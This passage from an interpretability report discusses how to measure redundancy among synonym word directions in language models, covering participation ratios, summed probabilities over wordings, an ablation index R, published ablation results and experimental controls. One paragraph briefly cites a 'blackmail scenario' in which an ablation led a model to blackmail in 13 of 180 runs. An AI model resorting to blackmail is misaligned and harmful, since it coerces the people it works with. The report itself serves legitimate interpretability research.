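For five words whose directions have a pairwise cosine of r = 0.4, the ratio is 5/1.64, or about 3.0. It would be 5 if the directions were perpendicular and 1 if they were identical. Adding more words at the same cosine raises the ratio slowly, but never above 1/r², which is 6.25 here.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a related measure, the number of dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance across J-lens directions. For the five words, the largest eigenvalue is 2.6 and the other four are 0.6 each, so one axis holds 52% of the total and each of the others holds 12%. Capturing 75% takes three axes, and capturing 90% takes all five. The participation ratio doesn't require a cut-off, but it reduces the whole pattern to one number.

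A low ratio doesn't show that words share a meaning. The 20 concept directions mentioned earlier, whose average cosine is 0.50, have a participation ratio of at most 3.5, although they stand for different concepts. An experimenter should therefore compare the cluster's ratio with the ratios for sets of five unrelated words. The ratio also depends on the choice of inner product, and it doesn't measure whether the model uses the directions.

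### Adding up the probability of every wording

If "forged" replaces "fake" in the output, the probability of "fake" falls, but the probability of the concept may not. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. A model may split its probability between "computer" and "PC". If only one is a listed answer, a wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

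The direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings. For a set G of words with one meaning, in context x,

P(G | x) = Σ_{z in G} P(z | x)

For a word of several tokens, P(z | x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If one wording is the beginning of another, as "Ren" is of "Renminbi", including both in the sum counts the same probability twice, so an experimenter can include only one of them.

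Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit the error from unknown synonyms. In their example, a person wants to submerge themselves in water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The other 0.10 may belong to synonyms of either. Even if all of it belonged to "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, so the missing synonyms can't change which answer ranks first.

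The same reasoning bounds the effect of an ablation. Suppose the five words for a fake passport have a total probability of 0.85 before the ablation and 0.60 after it. Of the other 0.40 after the ablation, 0.15 is on "expired" and 0.10 is on "stolen", which don't mean fake, and 0.15 is on words the experimenter hasn't classified. The concept's total probability is therefore between 0.60 and 0.75. It was at least 0.85 before, so it has fallen by at least 0.10, whatever the unclassified words are.

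Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which divides each answer's probability by its probability without the question. This helps compare a rare word such as "counterfeit" with a common one such as "false". But the results can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities, and their sum isn't the probability of the concept.

Listing the allowed words in the prompt also reduces the competition. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the answers and gave two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of predictions by models trained to follow instructions. In other models, concentrating probability on the listed answers sometimes lowered accuracy. An ablation experiment should avoid such lists because they reintroduce the removed word through the prompt and change how the model divides its probability.

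Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, also groups wordings by meaning. They sampled answers from a model, clustered those with the same meaning, and measured how uncertain the model was between meanings:

H = −Σ_G P(G | x) ln P(G | x)

A model that gives "fake" and "forged" a probability of 0.5 each has an ordinary entropy of 0.69 but a semantic entropy of 0, because the two words have the same meaning. After an ablation, semantic entropy helps to distinguish a category neighbour from a generic continuation. It is 0 if the model always writes "expired" and 2.3 if the model divides its probability evenly among ten unrelated meanings. It is also 0 if the model always writes "forged", so it has to accompany the summed probability of the synonyms, which shows whether the right meaning survived.

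### Comparing single removals with joint removal

If removing each word alone does little and removing them all does a lot, the words can stand in for one another. A simple index expresses this:

R = 1 − (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / E_all

Here E_i is the effect of removing word i alone, and E_all is the effect of removing the whole cluster. R is an illustrative measure, not an established one, although researchers have published the inverse of the ratio it contains.

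If each of five words independently contributes 20% of the effect, the effects of removing each word alone add up to the effect of removing all five, and R = 0. If any one of the words is enough to produce the full effect, removing just one changes nothing, and R = 1.

When the words share a component at r = 0.4, removing one sets its own score to zero and leaves each of the other four with 60% of its score. The total falls from 5 to 2.4 times a word's original score, a loss of 52%. The losses from the five single removals add up to 260% of the joint effect, so R = 1 − 2.6 = −1.6. A negative value means that the single removals partly remove the same thing.

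In the shared-component case, R = −(n − 1)r, so the index depends on the length of the list. Ten words with the same cosine would give −3.6. An experimenter should therefore report n alongside R or divide negative values by n − 1, which gives −0.4 for both lists.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits in terms of three kinds of gate, which give names to some of these cases. An ADDER gate sums independent contributions, an OR gate needs only one input, and an AND gate needs all of them. With five words, R is 0 for an ADDER, 1 for an OR and −4 for an AND.

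The paper proves that disrupting parts of a working circuit can reveal every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, whereas restoring parts of a disrupted circuit does the reverse. A removal curve combines both tests, because removing four of five words leaves the model in the same state as removing all five and putting one back. If one word restores the whole effect, the words form an OR gate.

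Removing any one word destroys the whole effect both in an AND gate and when five words all point in the same direction, so R and the curve cannot distinguish the two cases. The participation ratio can distinguish them, because it would be 1 for the five words that share a direction and may be as high as 5 for the AND gate.

### Why scores and behaviour can disagree

R is −1.6 when measured on the words' total score. Suppose the model can use the concept as long as at least one word keeps half its original score. After a single removal, each of the other words still has 60% of its original score, so behaviour doesn't change. Removing all five words leaves the model unable to use the concept. R is therefore 1 when measured on behaviour, even though the activation and the ablations are the same.

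A second removal leaves the remaining words with 43% and behaviour collapses, so an experimenter could still tell from the removal curve that this isn't an OR gate. But if a word needs only a quarter of its score, the curve no longer shows the difference. After four removals, the last word keeps 27%, and the model behaves exactly as if it had five complete backups. The results should include both behaviour and scores, because behaviour alone would suggest full redundancy and scores alone would suggest none.

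*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports such a disagreement in models that read images and text. It ablated heads that promote an answer from the model's prior knowledge over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer on many examples, but in 85.5% of these, ablating any single head did not. Ablating one head still lowered the score of the knowledge-based answer relative to its rival, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits across the models. Each head contributed to the answer, but usually too little to change it alone. In PaliGemma 3B, no single head was enough in only 35.3% of such examples, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

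This share has an advantage over R because it compares single and joint removal on the same example. Suppose each prompt in a test depends on only one of the cluster's five words, and each word matters in a fifth of the prompts. Removing any one word then destroys 20% of the answers, and removing all five destroys every answer, so R is 0 on average. The averages make it look as if all five words contribute equally to each prompt, but recording results prompt by prompt would show that each prompt depends on only one.

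R is also unreliable when the joint effect is small. In the blackmail scenario, removing 28 tokens together led to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If no single removal had any effect, R would be 1. But if each of the 28 single removals produced one case of blackmail by chance in 180 runs, the single effects would add up to 28 cases and R would be −1.15. The experiment would need many more runs to estimate R reliably.

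### Joint and single effects in published experiments

Several papers report the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects. A ratio of ρ corresponds to R = 1 − 1/ρ. Gong and colleagues found that the joint effect for the name movers and their backups was 1.9 times the sum, so R ≈ 0.47, about halfway between independent contributions and full backups.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Kendiukhov set related SAE features to zero and measured the effects on features in a later layer. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets, which gives R values of −0.35 and −0.69. For triplets, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of measured cases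 and larger in 0.14%.

Kendiukhov calls this pattern redundancy, although R is negative, because the features overlap and removing a third adds little to the damage from removing the first two. This report uses redundancy to describe what survives a removal, and a negative R indicates that removing one feature already does much of the damage. Readers comparing papers have to check which meaning each one uses.

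His numbers closely fit the shared-component formula, which predicts a ratio of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). Fitting the formula to the pairs gives r = 0.35, which predicts a ratio of 0.59 for triplets. But the match doesn't show that the directions overlap. Setting a feature to zero subtracts a fixed vector, so zeroing two features subtracts exactly the sum of their vectors, however much they overlap. The shortfall must therefore arise later in the network or from how the experiment measured the effects.

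*Accordion* (2026) shows that the result can depend on which parts an experimenter groups together. The paper studied a language model that runs some of its layers twice, and removed the second pass's contribution from three layers at a time. When the three layers were adjacent, removing all three contributions together did 15% to 33% as much damage as the three individual removals added up. When the layers were spaced apart, the figure was 96% to 103%, so R was close to zero.

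Removing the contributions of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by 24.65 units in total, or 8.22 on average, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07. On average, removing one layer's contribution was about as harmful as removing all three, and in two of the other adjacent groups it was clearly more harmful. A single removal can leave the other parts with an input that no longer suits them. If the same happens with words, R can fall below 1 − n, which is the lowest value possible when no single removal does more damage than removing all the words together.

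### Information shared between components

Researchers can also look for redundancy without removing anything, by measuring how much two components reveal about the same thing. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

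Information about a variable Y is redundant if either of two sources provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. If Y is the result of a fair coin toss and both sources show that result, they have one bit of redundant information. If the sources are two separate fair coin tosses and Y records whether they match, they have one bit of synergistic information, because neither toss alone gives any information about Y but together they determine it.

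To apply this to language models, researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they measured the information that was redundant at one token and stayed redundant at the next, and did the same for synergy. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs and ranked the heads. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant and those in the middle layers the most synergistic. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems less than adding it to the most synergistic heads or to random ones.

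The middle layers are also roughly where Gurnee and colleagues locate the workspace. This doesn't imply that synonyms are synergistic there, because the length of a head's output doesn't show which word it carries. The outputs of two heads could rise and fall in length together even if one head writes "fake" and the other writes "table".

The definition of redundant information takes the smaller of the amounts that the two sources carry about the target, so it can count information as redundant even when the sources share none. If the target Y consists of two independent coin tosses and each source shows a different one, each source carries one bit about Y. The formula then counts one bit as redundant.

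Two words can also share information without one serving as a backup for the other. Later layers may use only "fake" even though "forged" carries the same information, so removing "fake" would destroy the effect. Conversely, a backup that is inactive until "fake" is removed carries no information beforehand. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component.

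*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that decomposing all the components at once would take too much computation, so researchers calculate pairs. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same, and ranks each head by its average synergy minus its average redundancy to decide which to ablate. With ablations, a restriction to pairs would miss the clearest kind of backup. The interaction between two removals is

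I₁₂ = E₁₂ − E₁ − E₂

If any one of five words is enough, removing up to four of them has no effect, so the interaction within every group of two, three or four words is zero. The entire effect appears in the five-way interaction.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculated values for groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and other models. All were negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But it derived these values from statistical dependence between heads, so they don't measure the effect of removing the heads.

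For a synonym cluster, Gong and colleagues' method of finding backups is more useful. An experimenter would remove "fake" and then test whether removing "forged" has a larger effect than it did before. If the words are independent, the effect stays the same. In the shared-component example, it shrinks from 52 points of the total score to 22. If "fake" and "forged" are each other's only backups, the effect grows by 100 points. With more backups, it grows only after all but one have been removed.

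### Controls

Removing five random directions is too weak a control for removing five words. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, five random directions contain on average only 0.12% of an activation's squared length, and the words' directions may contain far more. The control must therefore match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used random perturbations of the same length as the change made by the ablation. In another, they rotated all the J-lens directions together at random, which preserves the cosine between every pair. Rotating a synonym cluster in the same way would give control directions with the same overlap but no connection to the words.

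Real words are a stricter control, because their directions lie where the model is active:

- Unrelated words such as "green" and "wooden" show how much damage any five words would do.
- Antonyms such as "genuine" and "authentic" show whether the effect comes from the concept of being fake or from the whole topic of authenticity.
- Category neighbours such as "expired" and "stolen" show whether the model has lost this particular fault or the idea that something is wrong with the passport.

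Each control set should have as many words as the cluster, with similar frequency and activity. The experimenter should also measure how removing the cluster affects tasks about the control words, and report these side effects separately, not only as part of a selectivity score like that of Fereidouni and colleagues.

A control can also remove something else that does similar damage. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, choosing from 5,000 random sets the 16 that most closely matched the original three in damage, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. If removing a similarly matched set of words raised "forged" as much as removing "fake" did, the rise would be a general response to damage.

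Renormalisation at the output can produce a high R even when the model's internal state is unchanged. Suppose the five words have a probability of 0.17 each, or 0.85 in total. Banning one at the output leaves 0.68 out of 0.83, so the cluster's share falls only from 0.85 to 0.82. Banning all five reduces it to zero. R, calculated on the summed probability, is therefore 0.82.

Using odds removes this effect. The cluster's odds against all other words are 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, and banning one word lowers them by exactly a fifth, to 4.5. Five such losses add up to the original odds, so R = 0. An experimenter should calculate R from the odds and also run the output ban as a control.

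The last control holds later layers fixed to separate what was present before the ablation from what the model adds afterwards. The experimenter records the outputs of the later heads and MLP blocks in the intact run and reuses them in the ablated run, with the final normalisation also frozen. If "forged" rises only when those outputs can change, the substitute depends on how the later layers respond to the ablation.

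Experiments that freeze a few components also need a comparison in which randomly chosen components are frozen. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight documented backup heads, the model's margin for the right name fell by 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the result varied widely between runs.

Their accounting also shows why the control should cover more than the suspected backups. Removing the name movers eliminated their direct contribution of 2.52 to the margin. The direct contribution of the documented backups then rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads, which had been negative overall, rose by 1.17. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads that were not on the list of backups.

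Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, and the effect of ablating a backup grew in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. This is closer to the proportional response Ahmad and colleagues describe than to a switch that turns on at a threshold. But the seven heads that followed Ahmad and colleagues' rule in this task all opposed the signal, so their account doesn't cover the backups directly.

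In tasks where the model uses the concept without writing it, a one-sided version of the clamp described earlier is more suitable than fixing all the later layers. It caps the score of each remaining synonym at its normal level but lets the score fall below that. If all the later layers were fixed, the ablation would appear to do nothing, because those layers have to process the change before the answer can change.

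### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different combinations of results. A single test may not distinguish them, because two mechanisms can cancel each other out. If overlapping directions lower R and repair raises it, R may be close to zero, as it would be for independent words. The table's predictions for meaning and wording assume that the edit removes only the wording part of each word direction. Its predictions for rebuilding assume that the other three mechanisms are absent.

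| Test | Shared component | Separate directions | Meaning apart from wording | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the word directions | well below n | close to n | low for the meaning parts, high for the wording parts | no prediction |
| Odds of a synonym against unrelated words after one removal | fall | stay the same | stay the same | rise |
| Removal curve for the words' total score | steep, then flat | straight if the words are equally active | straight if the words are equally active | flat while other words can take over |
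| R on scores | negative | about 0 | about 0 | above 0 |
| R on behaviour | up to 1, depending on how much score a word needs | 0 if the words add up, 1 if any one is enough | undefined if the task needs only the meaning, because E_all is near 0 | above 0 |
| One word removed, synonyms capped at their normal level | same as without the cap | same as without the cap | same as without the cap | concept weakened or lost |
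| Whole cluster removed at every later layer, in a task that doesn't need the word | concept lost | concept lost | concept kept | concept lost, unless the model rebuilds it outside the cluster |
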